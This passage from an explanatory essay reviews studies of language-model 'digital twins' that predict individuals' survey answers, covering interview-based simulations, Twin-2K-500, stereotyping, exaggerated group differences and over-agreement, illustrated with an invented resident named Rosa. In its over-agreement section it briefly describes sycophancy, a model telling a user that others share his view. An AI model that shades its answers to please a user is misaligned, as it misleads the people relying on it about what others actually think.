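Some GSS questions nearly duplicated the interview script, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. Park and colleagues dropped 27 such questions and scored the remaining 150. With all 177 questions, the interview simulations would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%. The survey simulations had access to answers to closely related questions, though never to the answer being predicted. For instance, the model could use a person's view on sex between 14-to-16-year-olds to predict their view on sex before marriage.

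### What each kind of record adds

The table shows accuracy and normalised accuracy on the 150 questions. The last column shows how much of the gap between the demographic score and the participants' own test-retest agreement each simulation closes. For the combined record this is (72.8 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4), or 65%.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of gap closed |
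|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | −4% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0% |
| Survey | 69.3% | 0.87 | 47% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 47% |
| Combined | 72.8% | 0.92 | 65% |
| Combined, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 0.95 | 77% |
| Participants' own retest | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

(Park and colleagues' own normalised figures are up to 0.01 higher, because they divide person by person before averaging.)

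Demographics add very little. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone scores 59.3%. Knowing someone's ideology, party, race, gender and age raises that by about one point, while an interview raises it by ten. Interviews and surveys score almost the same, but combining them adds more than three points, so each must contain information that the other lacks.

Using interviews instead of demographics raised the score by about nine points with both models. On the same 150 questions, GPT-4o scored 56.2% with demographics, 65.6% with interviews and 68.3% with both, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored about four points higher in each case. GPT-4o with interviews also beat Claude Opus 5.5 with demographics by five points, so at least on these questions, using a stronger model didn't make up for having little information about the person.

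The simulations also reflect differences between people. For questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues estimated how strongly the attitudes underlying the predicted and actual answers correlated across people. The correlation was 0.64 for the combined simulations, compared with 0.76 between the participants' own two sets of answers. For yes-or-no questions, the figures were 0.76 and 0.88.

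The personality results are weaker than they look. The correlation with participants' trait scores rises from 0.73 with demographics to 0.86 with the combined record, but it is calculated across the five traits within each person, so a model can do well by knowing which traits people generally score high on. When calculated across people, the correlation is only 0.56 for the interview simulations, compared with 0.86 for the retest.

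#### Predicting the later answers instead

The survey answers in the prompt come from the same session as the answers the model has to predict. Any passing mood or habit of ticking boxes affects both, which may inflate the accuracy of the survey and combined simulations. Park and colleagues also scored the simulations against the answers participants gave two weeks later. Accuracy with demographics hardly moved, at 60.3%, but it fell to 68.5% with interviews, 67.7% with surveys and 70.7% with both. On these figures the combined record closes 54% of the gap rather than 65%, and 54% is the more relevant figure for a simulation that has to answer questions asked at a later date.

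#### Learning from other people's answers

The 75.2% in the table comes from Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on other participants' records and answers to the target questions. They tested it only on people outside the training data. Before this training, the model scored 69.0% with the combined record. When they trained it with demographics alone, it scored only 62.2%. Training on other people's answers was therefore most useful when the model also had a detailed record of the person.

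Much simpler methods can do nearly as well when other people's answers to the target question are available. Decision trees that used only demographics and survey answers scored 72.6%, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5 with the combined record. They scored 69.8% when trained on just 200 people's answers to the target question. A researcher who already has a few hundred such answers may not need a language model. Neither the trees nor the fine-tuning is possible for a new statement that no one has answered yet.

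### Which parts of the interview matter?

Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants and labelled whether each one stated the answer to a GSS question, implied it, or did neither. The transcripts stated 10.5% of the answers, and stated or implied 41.4%. Coverage depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Stated | Stated or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 32% | 70% |
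| Self-description | 16% | 72% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |

The last two rows are closest to the question of what someone would agree with. Even after two hours of conversation, people had almost never stated the opinion being predicted, so the model had to infer it. Some of these inferences are fairly direct. One participant didn't trust banks and preferred credit unions, which is strong evidence of how much confidence they have in banks. Others are much less direct, such as inferring a participant's view on the death penalty from their remark about being very liberal on almost everything, which relies on what liberals usually think.

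On questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor implied, the interview simulations still beat the demographic ones by five points. Park and colleagues conclude that finding and inferring answers in the transcript doesn't explain the whole benefit of the interviews. This is plausible, but the same model labeled the questions and made the predictions, and it may have used weak hints in transcripts it labeled as not implying the answer.

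In the 2024 version, Park and colleagues tested shortened and summarised interview transcripts with GPT-4o on a random subset of 100 participants. Normalised accuracy was 0.85 with full interviews, 0.83 with bullet-point summaries, 0.79 with 80% of each transcript removed, and 0.71 with demographics. With Claude Opus 5.5, the scores are 69.4% for the full text, 68.7% for the summaries and 67.1% for the shortened transcripts.

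A fifth of the interview provides roughly three quarters of the full interview's advantage over demographics, probably because people reveal the same things repeatedly. Someone's religion, money worries and politics come up in stories about childhood, work and health, so most passages contain some of the useful information. The summaries lose little accuracy even though they keep only the content and remove the person's way of speaking, so the content seems to matter much more than how the person speaks.

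The decision trees show that the record's content also has to stay fairly specific to improve the answers. When Park and colleagues trained the trees on an embedding of each transcript, accuracy was 61.6%, slightly worse than with the five demographic facts.

These results are averages over 150 questions, so they are less informative about any single question. Rosa's support for public services might come up ten times in an interview, so a random fifth of the interview would probably still show it. But she mentioned the turbines only once, so removing 80% of the record at random would remove that remark four times out of five. Losing it would hardly change the average score.

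### Why the economic games did not improve

In the dictator game, a participant receives $5 and decides how much to give to another participant. The other games concern trust, contributions to a shared pot, and cooperation. Across the five games, the average error was 0.27 of the possible range with demographics and 0.29 with the combined record. The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 on retest.

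The interviews contained little relevant information. No transcript stated how the person would play the games, and Claude Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Predictions only faintly tracked who was more generous or trusting than others, with an average correlation across people of 0.11 using interviews and 0.04 using demographics. But the participants were not very consistent themselves, with a retest correlation of 0.44. Among the 200 people for whom Park and colleagues compared interviews with demographics, participants made the same choice in 53% of games when they played again.

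A long record can therefore be useless for a particular question. Two hours of material about Rosa's childhood, job and health might contain nothing that helps a model predict whether she thinks 16-year-olds should vote, and a high average score on other topics wouldn't make the model's guess on this one any better.

Two separate runs of the interview simulations gave the same answer to 96% of GSS questions, although only 69% of their answers were correct. The model makes mostly the same mistakes each time, so running the simulation again won't reveal them.

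### Smaller gains in other studies

The test by Jia and colleagues on the Dutch household panel, published in May 2026, found a much smaller benefit. They sampled 500 respondents for each of two tasks and built four kinds of persona. The simplest contained 34 background facts, such as age, income and household composition. The next added a profile that GPT-5.4 had written from the respondent's earlier answers. The other two added retrieval, one by shared words and the other by meaning.

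In one task, the model used answers to one-off surveys from before 2023 to predict answers to the panel's regular questionnaires in 2023. The share of exact matches was:

| Information in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 51.5% | 48.6% |
| Background and profile | 52.1% | 52.8% | 49.7% |
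| With retrieval by words | 52.9% | 53.6% | 51.0% |
| With retrieval by meaning | 53.1% | 53.4% | 51.0% |

Using everything known about a respondent's earlier answers improved results by between two and two and a half points over using the background facts alone. Retrieval accounted for about one point of that gain, and it made little difference whether the program searched by words or by meaning.

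The richer personas helped more with the overall distribution of answers. On a measure where 0 means the predicted and actual distributions are identical, GPT-5.4 improved from 0.53 with no information to 0.31 with retrieval by meaning. The personas still reproduced individual patterns of answers poorly. Jia and colleagues sorted the respondents into groups with similar answers, did the same for the personas, and checked whether the groups matched. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, eleven of the twelve combinations of persona and model scored between 0 and 0.011, and the other scored 0.133.

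For the same study's personas with retrieval by words, running on GPT-5.4, the best predictor of a correct answer was how much people's answers to the question varied. Personas did well when most people gave the same answer and badly when opinions were spread out. They also did better for respondents whose answers were common and on questions with fewer options. Age, gender and type of household made little difference.

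Jia and colleagues argue that the main limit is the question's mix of possible answers, because better retrieval and different models changed so little. Their claim about the question is well supported, but I would be more careful about ruling out the record. Their personas contained only a summary of each respondent's history and a selection from it, while Park and colleagues put their whole record of each person in the prompt. The Dutch study also predicts later answers from surveys on other topics, so some of the errors come from people who changed their minds, and its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

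Other results are mixed too. The 164-outcome study by Peng and colleagues found almost no gain in accuracy over demographics alone. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, from a polling firm, reports that adding voter-file data, statements of attitude and a better model didn't reliably help, and that predictions of Donald Trump's job approval got worse. Its explanation is that the model hasn't been trained on how these facts relate to the answers, whereas an ordinary survey regression is fitted to those relationships. The fine-tuning result fits this explanation well, because fine-tuning trains the model on them. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a test with 996 US participants in which the information supplied about each person ranged from none to verbatim interviews. The researchers concluded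 that simulation suits exploratory work and shouldn't replace measurement.

### Eight distortions across the whole sample

Simulations can also misrepresent the sample as a whole. Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions and calculated how much of each disappears when the combined record replaces demographics. For example, on GSS questions with ordered answers, answers simulated from demographics have 0.70 times the spread of the real answers. With the combined record, the figure is 0.87, which closes 57% of the gap between simulated and real spread.

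| Distortion | Share removed |
|---|---|
| Average answers are too high or too low | 50% |
| Answers vary too little between people | 57% |
| The distribution of answers is wrong | 49% |
| Answers to different questions correlate too strongly | 60% |
| Attitudes fall too neatly along one dimension | 64% |
| Attitudes follow ideology too closely | 60% |
| Experimental effects are too large | 46% |
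| Choices in games are too close to maximising earnings | No reliable reduction |

The median is 53.5%, and it rises to 69.3% with the fine-tuned model. The estimate for experimental effects is the least certain (confidence interval 27% to 73%) because there were only five experiments.

The 2024 version's finding that interviews narrowed the differences in accuracy between racial groups has not held up. In Stanford HAI's *AI agents simulate 1052 individuals personalities with impressive accuracy*, Park explained that interviews include people's idiosyncrasies, so models fall back on racial generalisations less often. With Claude Opus 5.5, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted racial groups on the GSS is 3.6 points with interviews and 1.8 with demographics. Some of this may reflect how consistently people repeat their answers, since the participants' own retest agreement differs by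 3.7 points between the groups. The gap between ideological groups does shrink, from 7.9 points with demographics to 5.2 with the combined record.

For attributing opinions, the most important distortions are in the links between attitudes. Even with interviews, simulated answers to different questions correlate about twice as strongly as real answers do. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 GSS on 52 attitudes, using personas made from demographic traits. Park and colleagues draw on that work for their measures of excessive correlation, collapse onto one dimension and ideological sorting.

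### Why one opinion can predict another

A person's opinions can be connected because they follow from the same ideology, or because they spread together through families, churches and groups of friends. They can also depend on the same underlying belief about how the world works. For instance, people who think natural things are healthier are often more doubtful about vaccines.

A model could predict one opinion from another just by noticing that the two statements are similar. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025), Ma and Powell tested whether GPT-4o could do more than that. They asked 376 US adults to rate their agreement with 64 statements on a five-point scale. Opinions on quite different subjects were often correlated. For example, agreement that the government should prioritise climate change had a correlation of 0.58 with agreement that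 more guns are bad for society.

They then gave GPT-4o one statement, with an invented person's answer to it, and asked how that person would answer another statement. They tried every pair of statements and every possible answer, then calculated how strongly GPT-4o linked each pair. These links had a correlation of 0.80 with the real ones. For pairs with dissimilar wording, the correlation was still 0.77.

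In a separate experiment, GPT-4o predicted each participant's response to a statement from three or eight of their other responses. Ma and Powell chose either the statements most similar to the one being predicted or dissimilar statements that correlated well with it. They also trained a statistical model on the human data, which gives a rough upper limit on how well the responses can be predicted.

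| Answers in the prompt | GPT-4o | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 similar | 43.5% | 47.7% |
| 8 similar | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 3 dissimilar | 40.4% | 44.4% |
| 8 dissimilar | 41.9% | 45.5% |

With eight answers of either kind, GPT-4o's score was 78% of the way from chance (29.4%) to the statistical model's score, so it clearly captured something about which opinions go together. But the dissimilar case was easier in the test than it would be in practice, because Ma and Powell used the human answers to find the most informative dissimilar statements. A program with only Rosa's memory store would have to guess which of her opinions were relevant.

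GPT-4o also greatly exaggerated the links between statements. The real correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, with most in the middle, while GPT-4o's clustered near −1 and 1. Its rankings also followed similarity of wording too closely, usually placing a link too high when two statements were less related than their wording suggested and too low when they were more related.

A model can exaggerate the link between two opinions without becoming less accurate. Suppose half the people in Rosa's town support each of two policies, and the correlation between them is 0.58. Someone who supports one policy then has a 79% chance of supporting the other. A model that estimates the chance at 99% will make the same guess as one that estimates 79%, and be right just as often, but it will be far too confident in the 21% of cases where the guess is wrong.

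The exaggeration does more damage when the evidence conflicts. On the turbines, Rosa's party and her petition might suggest yes, while her remark about the bay suggests no. A model that overrates the links between left-wing opinions could give her party and petition more weight than that remark, which is the only thing she has said about turbines. A complete record and perfect retrieval might not prevent this, because the mistake is in how the model weighs the evidence.

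## Do the answers describe the person or the person's group?

A model that gives too much weight to Rosa's party will answer S2, on building more turbines, as it would for any 61-year-old left-wing voter. That answer is a stereotype, and it is wrong about Rosa even if it is right about most people who share her profile.

Some invented figures show how this happens. Suppose 75% of left-wing voters in Rosa's town want more turbines. Someone who knows only her party should put the chance that she agrees with S2 at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. But Rosa has also said that turbines spoil the bay (M1). If 30% of residents who oppose new turbines would say this, but only 5% of those who want them, an opponent is six times as likely as a supporter to make the remark. The odds that she agrees then drop to 1 to 2, a chance of 33%, so "disagree" becomes the better answer.

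A model can miss that answer in two ways. If the memory store is thin, or retrieval leaves M1 out of the prompt, the chance of agreement stays at 75%. If M1 is in the prompt but the model treats it as only twice as likely to come from an opponent as from a supporter, the chance is still 60%. The model answers "agree" both times, so the answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. Better retrieval would help if M1 was missing, but not if the model gave it too little weight.

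### Five hundred answers per person

Twin-2K-500 made it possible to test for this on a large scale. Toubia and colleagues collected the data in four waves in early 2025. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first wave, 2,058 finished all four. Those who finished spent almost two and a half hours on the four waves and earned $37 each. They answered 279 questions about personality, 85 that tested reasoning and knowledge, 34 about economic choices and 14 about demographics. They also took part in a pricing study and 16 experiments on biases in judgement.

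In their first test, Toubia and colleagues held out the pricing study and the bias experiments. They had no demographics-only baseline to compare with the twins' 71.72%, so the advantage over guessing could have come from hundreds of answers or from a few facts such as age and party.

Peng and colleagues then invited the same people back for a "mega-study". The 23 co-authors designed 19 new studies in their own fields, on subjects such as privacy, news, luxury goods, hiring and politics. They publicly registered the studies and 164 outcomes in advance, including how willing a participant was to share a particular article and how likely they were to apply for a particular job. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of the original participants took part in at least one study. Each person's twin then answered the same questions, using GPT-4.1 with that person's whole record (about 128,000 characters)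 in the prompt.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Empty profile | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of answers to the 14 demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, which is not statistically significant. It did raise the correlation across people, meaning that the twins better predicted who would answer higher and who lower. But the correlation was still weak, at 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

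Some of that 4% may have nothing to do with the people described. The empty profile gives the model no information about anyone, so it should score zero. It scores 0.080 because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to the version. The same effect probably contributes to the figures for demographics and the full record.

The twins' results also varied by subject. Correlations were higher for tests of thinking and questions about how people interact with technology, and lower for politics and questions where one answer makes a person look good.

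Changing the model made little difference. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several Gemini models up to Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero did best, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. A summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well as the full record.

*Science Advances* has since published the study. The news release on Scimex, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, describes the twins as closer to generic personas than to the people they represent. In September 2026, Science News covered the study under the headline *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*. However, the study's main results come from a model released in April 2025, and even Gemini 3 Pro is well behind the best models of December 2026.

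### Stereotyping or too little information?

Peng and colleagues tested for stereotyping more directly. They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between the twins' answers and each of three other sets of answers.

| Distance from the full-record twin's answers to | Average |
|---|---|
| The answers of a demographics-only persona | 0.132 |
| The answers of an empty profile | 0.175 |
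| The real person's answers | 0.252 |

The twins' answers were closer to those of a persona made from 14 facts than to those of the people whose records the twins were given. The twins' answers also varied less than the participants' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely heavily on demographics and stay too close to the model's default answers, a fault they call insufficient individuation.

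The distances are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because even a perfect forecaster could produce the same pattern. Suppose people's answers to a question have a variance of 1. Let *D* be the best possible prediction from demographics, meaning the average answer of everyone with those demographics, and let *F* be the best possible prediction from the full record. If demographics explain a share $R_D^2$ of the variance and the full record explains $R_F^2$, the average squared distances are

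$$\text{from } F \text{ to } D = R_F^2 - R_D^2, \qquad \text{from } F \text{ to the real answers} = 1 - R_F^2.$$

With shares of 10% and 30%, the distances are 0.2 and 0.7. This forecaster uses all the evidence correctly, yet its predictions are much closer to the demographic predictions than to the people's real answers. They would be closer to the real answers only if the record explained more than 55% of the variance. The forecaster's answers would also vary too little, with a standard deviation about 0.55 times that of the real ones. Peng and colleagues used absolute distances, which changes the figures but not the argument.

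Peng and colleagues tested how much the record could have revealed about the new questions using XGBoost, a standard program that learns sets of decision trees from examples. For each of 106 outcomes, they trained it on some participants' records and answers to the target question, then had it predict the other participants' answers. Even with 650 people to learn from, the correlation across people between predicted and actual answers stayed below 0.29. XGBoost was only marginally more accurate with the full record than with demographics alone, as were the twins.

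XGBoost starts with no assumptions about left-wing voters or retired women, so its results can't come from stereotypes in existing text. Much of the twins' failure to improve on demographics must therefore come from the record, which contains little information about how people would answer in the new studies. But some of the failure also comes from the language model. The twins matched an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people in correlation, but only one trained on about 75 in accuracy. They were better at ranking people than at predicting the level of their answers. The twins' mean answer differed from the participants' mean by an average of 0.352 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes.

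### Why the interview study looks better

The results of Park and colleagues seem hard to reconcile with this. In their study, an interview raised accuracy by about nine points compared with demographics, with both GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-4o is older than GPT-4.1, so a stronger model can't be the reason for the difference.

Whether a study correlates across questions or across people no longer explains the gap either, because the current version of the interview study reports a correlation across people of 0.64 for its combined simulations. That correlation is for underlying attitudes, which tends to make it higher than one for the answers themselves, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.64 and 0.20.

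Peng and colleagues also objected that nobody could tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The later check by Park and colleagues suggests that overlap explains only some of the benefit, since interviews still helped on questions whose answers the transcripts neither stated nor implied.

Another possible reason is that people reveal more in conversation than in questionnaires. The interview study is evidence against this, because survey answers did as well there as interviews. But those survey answers came from the GSS, as did most of the questions being predicted, and a participant's views on one moral question are a good guide to their views on another. The Twin-2K-500 record consists mostly of personality scales and reasoning tests, which don't help much in predicting answers to the mega-study's questions about topics like algorithmic hiring and online advertising.

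The best explanation seems to be how closely the record matches the question in subject. This also fits the results for the economic games, the one part of the interview study where a rich record didn't help, because the interviews hardly touched on them. Neither study tests this explanation directly. A direct test would compare predictions from two records of the same people, one close in subject to the new questions and one distant.

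The studies also differ in how familiar their questions are. The GSS has run for decades, and models' training data probably includes a lot about its results, while many of the mega-study's questions were new. Familiarity does affect twins' answers. One experiment in the mega-study tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the option they start with. The twins showed a strong effect in a famous version of the experiment and none in a new version. Peng and colleagues suspect that the twins repeated published findings. This shows that familiar questions can make a group's average answer look right, but not that they help a model tell people apart.

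A smaller study tested how well models predict the same people's views on familiar and new questions. Researchers from MIT and other institutions built HugAgent, a benchmark with interviews of 54 people and 1,742 test items on subjects such as universal healthcare, public surveillance and denser housing. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports in *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) that the best model inferred participants' current beliefs with 77.56% accuracy. In hypothetical situations the participants hadn't discussed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 68.61% accuracy. Participants matched their own earlier answers 85.66% of the time.

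New situations were harder, but the interviews still helped a great deal with them. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 39.83% without the person's interview to 63.11% with it. More rounds of interview didn't reliably help, and Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on new situations fell from 61.79% to 58.96% as it received more of them. The models had most trouble telling whether a new situation would change someone's mind. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about this only 49.36% of the time, but when it did predict a change, it got the direction right in 88.89% of cases.

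### A pull in one direction

Some of the twins' wrong answers describe neither the person nor the group. In the data of Toubia and colleagues, about 45% of participants somewhat or strongly supported more deportations, but 74.1% of the twins opposed them. About 45% of participants refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but protected against a flu with a 10% risk, while only 4% of the twins refused it. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number, 54.

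The mega-study found more of these shifts. Twins were more likely than their human counterparts to believe that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They favoured regulation of hidden fees more, accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive. They also knew more and reasoned more strictly than the participants, which Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality.

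A longer description of the person doesn't necessarily counter this pull. DAPLab, a Columbia University lab that lists both Twin-2K-500 and the mega-study among its work, reports that richer persona descriptions led to more progressive answers, an effect it calls a "blue-shift". If that holds for Rosa's town, adding detail to a conservative neighbour's profile could make the attributions worse.

It is hard to tell from the answers for Rosa alone whether a model has a default leaning or is stereotyping her. A model that leans towards renewable energy and one that treats her as a typical left-wing voter would both answer "agree" on turbines. The difference shows only when the prompt describes other people, because a default leaning shifts the answers for left-wing and right-wing residents in the same direction, while stereotyping pushes them further apart.

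### Exaggerated groups

The distance between groups is also a better test of stereotyping than the distances in the mega-study. If left-wing voters rate turbines one point higher than right-wing voters on average, a perfect forecaster's average predictions will also differ by one point, however little information it has about each voter. If the twins' average ratings differ by three points, the twins are exaggerating the difference between the groups.

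The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, checked for this when it compared AI-generated survey answers with high-quality opinion polls. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The centre's main report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concludes that surveys of digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

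Exaggerated differences and near-universal answers can have the same cause, even when the model is right about the groups. Suppose Rosa's town has 60 left-wing voters, of whom 42 (70%) want more turbines, and 40 right-wing voters, of whom 16 (40%) do. A model has learned these shares exactly but is told only each resident's party. If it has to give one answer per person, it can give each person their party's more common answer, or vary its answers so that each party's total is right.

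| | Real answers | Likelier answer for each person | Answers drawn at random from the party's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing voters who agree | 70% | 100% | about 70% |
| Right-wing voters who agree | 40% | 0% | about 40% |
| Town as a whole | 58% | 60% | about 58% |
| Residents predicted correctly | | 66 of 100 | about 56 of 100 |

Choosing the more likely answer for each party makes each party unanimous and turns a 30-point difference between them into a 100-point difference. This method predicts more residents correctly than any other that uses party alone, and it gets the town's total almost right, so a tester who looked only at accuracy and the overall share would prefer it. But all 34 of its mistakes are about residents who disagree with most of their own party, as Rosa does. Reporting a probability, such as 70%, avoids having to choose one answer.

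A model's beliefs about groups can also be wrong. In an early test, Verasight gave a model personas made from demographics. Estimates for Black and Hispanic respondents were off by about 15 points on average, and errors for small subgroups reached 30 points. The model predicted that about 20% of the people who disapproved of Donald Trump approved of him. On a question about limiting zoning rules to allow more housing, it predicted the wrong leading side, overstated both support and opposition, and produced almost no "don't know" answers. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in such results, but they agree with Pew's.

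In the mega-study, Peng and colleagues trained another XGBoost model to predict each twin's accuracy from the person's demographics. Twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. They were more accurate for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance than for those at either extreme.

The result for moderates may partly reflect the scoring. Twins' answers vary too little, and partial credit gives middling answers a higher score when the person's answer is also near the middle. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that always answers 4 scores 1 for a person who answers 4, but only 0.5 for a person who answers 7. If moderates choose the middle of the scale more often, their twins will look more accurate without representing them any better. The scoring is less likely to explain the differences by education and income.

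Researchers described most of these problems before anyone built twins from long records. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that models represent some groups' opinions poorly, and that telling a model which group to answer for doesn't guarantee that it will match the group's views. In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT personas with respondents to a long-running US election survey. The overall averages looked remarkably similar, but the links between demographics and opinions often didn't match. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) note that later research has generally cited that study as a success for the models. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) studied flattening, in which a model makes the members of a group too alike. A model can flatten a group while also exaggerating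 its differences from other groups, as the likelier-answer method does in Rosa's town.

### Swapping the profile and the memories

A tester can find out what a particular system relies on by changing one part of the prompt at a time. First keep Rosa's memories fixed and change her party. Then restore her party and change the remark about turbines, so that she told her neighbour they look fine in the bay. If *a*(*p*, *m*) is the system's answer for profile *p* and memories *m*, and *p*′ and *m*′ are the changed versions, the two effects are

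$$\text{profile effect} = \text{average of } |a(p', m) - a(p, m)|, \qquad \text{memory effect} = \text{average of } |a(p, m') - a(p, m)|.$$

The table shows how three invented systems might answer S2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Party in the profile | Remark about turbines | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | Against | 2 | 6 | 5 |
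| Right-wing | Against | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Left-wing | In favour | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Right-wing | In favour | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| **Profile effect** | | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| **Memory effect** | | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The top row shows the answers for the real Rosa. Systems B and C both wrongly predict that she wants more turbines, so that row doesn't distinguish them. The swaps show that System B's answer changes with the party, while System C gives its default answer whoever is in the prompt. Swapping also avoids the problem with the distances in the mega-study, because the tester chooses a memory that bears directly on the question. If the answer doesn't change when that memory is reversed, a lack of information can't be the reason.

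The profile effect shouldn't always be zero. In the figures at the start, a left-wing voter who had complained about turbines had a 33% chance of wanting more of them. If only 40% of right-wing voters want turbines, one who made the same complaint has a 10% chance. If the left-wing voter had instead made an equally strong remark in favour, the chance would be 95%. A perfect forecaster's estimate would therefore change by 23 points when the party changes and by about 61 when the remark changes. The more direct the evidence in the memory store, the smaller the profile effect should be. The store has no evidence on S3, about votes at 16, so any change in the answer when the party changes comes from the stereotype.

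The test needs controls. Running the unchanged prompt several times shows how much the answers vary by chance. Changing an irrelevant memory, such as the amount of Rosa's heating bill, shows whether the answers shift even when the edit shouldn't affect them. The tester should also change one fact at a time, since changing party, age and job together makes it impossible to tell which one affected the answers.

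The memories can also contain clues to the person's group. Rosa's petition for public buses suggests left-wing politics even if her profile lists different politics, so a system could stereotype her and still show a small profile effect. A tester could detect this by removing the petition from every version of the prompt. With real people, a tester can swap the 14 demographic answers between two participants in Twin-2K-500, keep their other answers the same, and check which person's views each twin predicts better.

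## Why might a model attribute too much agreement?

Over-agreement means that a model predicts agreement more often than people actually agree. A stereotype can lead to too much or too little predicted agreement, because the model assigns Rosa whatever view is typical of her group.

Over-agreement is easy to confuse with a lean towards the word "yes" and with sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to side with its user. A model that leans towards "yes" will give that answer both when asked whether Rosa wants more turbines and when asked whether she wants building to stop. If Karim writes that he opposes the turbines and asks what Rosa thinks of S2, the statement that more should be built, a sycophantic model will tell him that she opposes them too. This answer attributes disagreement, and it happens to be right. Either tendency can cause over-agreement, but each can also occur without it.

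### Counting agreements and disagreements separately

Suppose a tester has Rosa's own answers to 100 statements, and she accepts 50 of them. The model recognises 95% of her agreements but only 40% of her disagreements. On average, the results look like this:

| | Model says "agree" | Model says "disagree" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa agrees | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Rosa disagrees | 30 | 20 | 50 |
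| Total | 77.5 | 22.5 | 100 |

The model is right 67.5% of the time and predicts agreement for 77.5% of the statements. Its predictions of agreement are right 61% of the time (47.5 of every 77.5), compared with 89% for its predictions of disagreement (20 of every 22.5).

A different set of statements could hide the problem. If Rosa accepted 90 of the 100, the same model would score 89.5%, and a program that always said "agree" would score 90%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a test of reasoning with yes-or-no answers, therefore uses the lower of the two accuracies instead of their average. By that measure, the model scores 40% and a program that always gives the same answer scores zero.

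Language models show this pattern when they judge other models' work. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge with exactly those rates would still be right 91% of the time. Rejecting an item whenever at least 4 of the 14 models objected worked better than a majority vote, but still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback. The newest judges date from 2025, and finding a mistake in code feedback is a different task from recognising that Rosa would object to something. The study therefore shows that the asymmetry in the table is realistic, but not that it occurs when models attribute views to people.

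#### Recovering the true share

If the tester knows both error rates, they can work back from the model's answers to the true share of agreement. Let *θ* be the share of statements the person accepts, *q*<sub>1</sub> the share of agreements the model recognises, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the share of disagreements it recognises. The model says "agree" to the agreements it recognises and the disagreements it misses, so the share it reports is

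$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Solving for *θ* gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.775 + 0.40 - 1}{0.95 + 0.40 - 1} = \frac{0.175}{0.35} = 0.5.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, for models that grade other models. The paper also shows when the uncorrected share is too high. With the rates in the example, that share is too high for anyone who accepts fewer than 92% of the statements and too low for anyone who accepts more.

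The correction recovers the total number of agreements but can't identify which 30 of the 77.5 attributed agreements are wrong. It therefore helps someone estimate how much support a set of proposals has, but not vote on Rosa's behalf.

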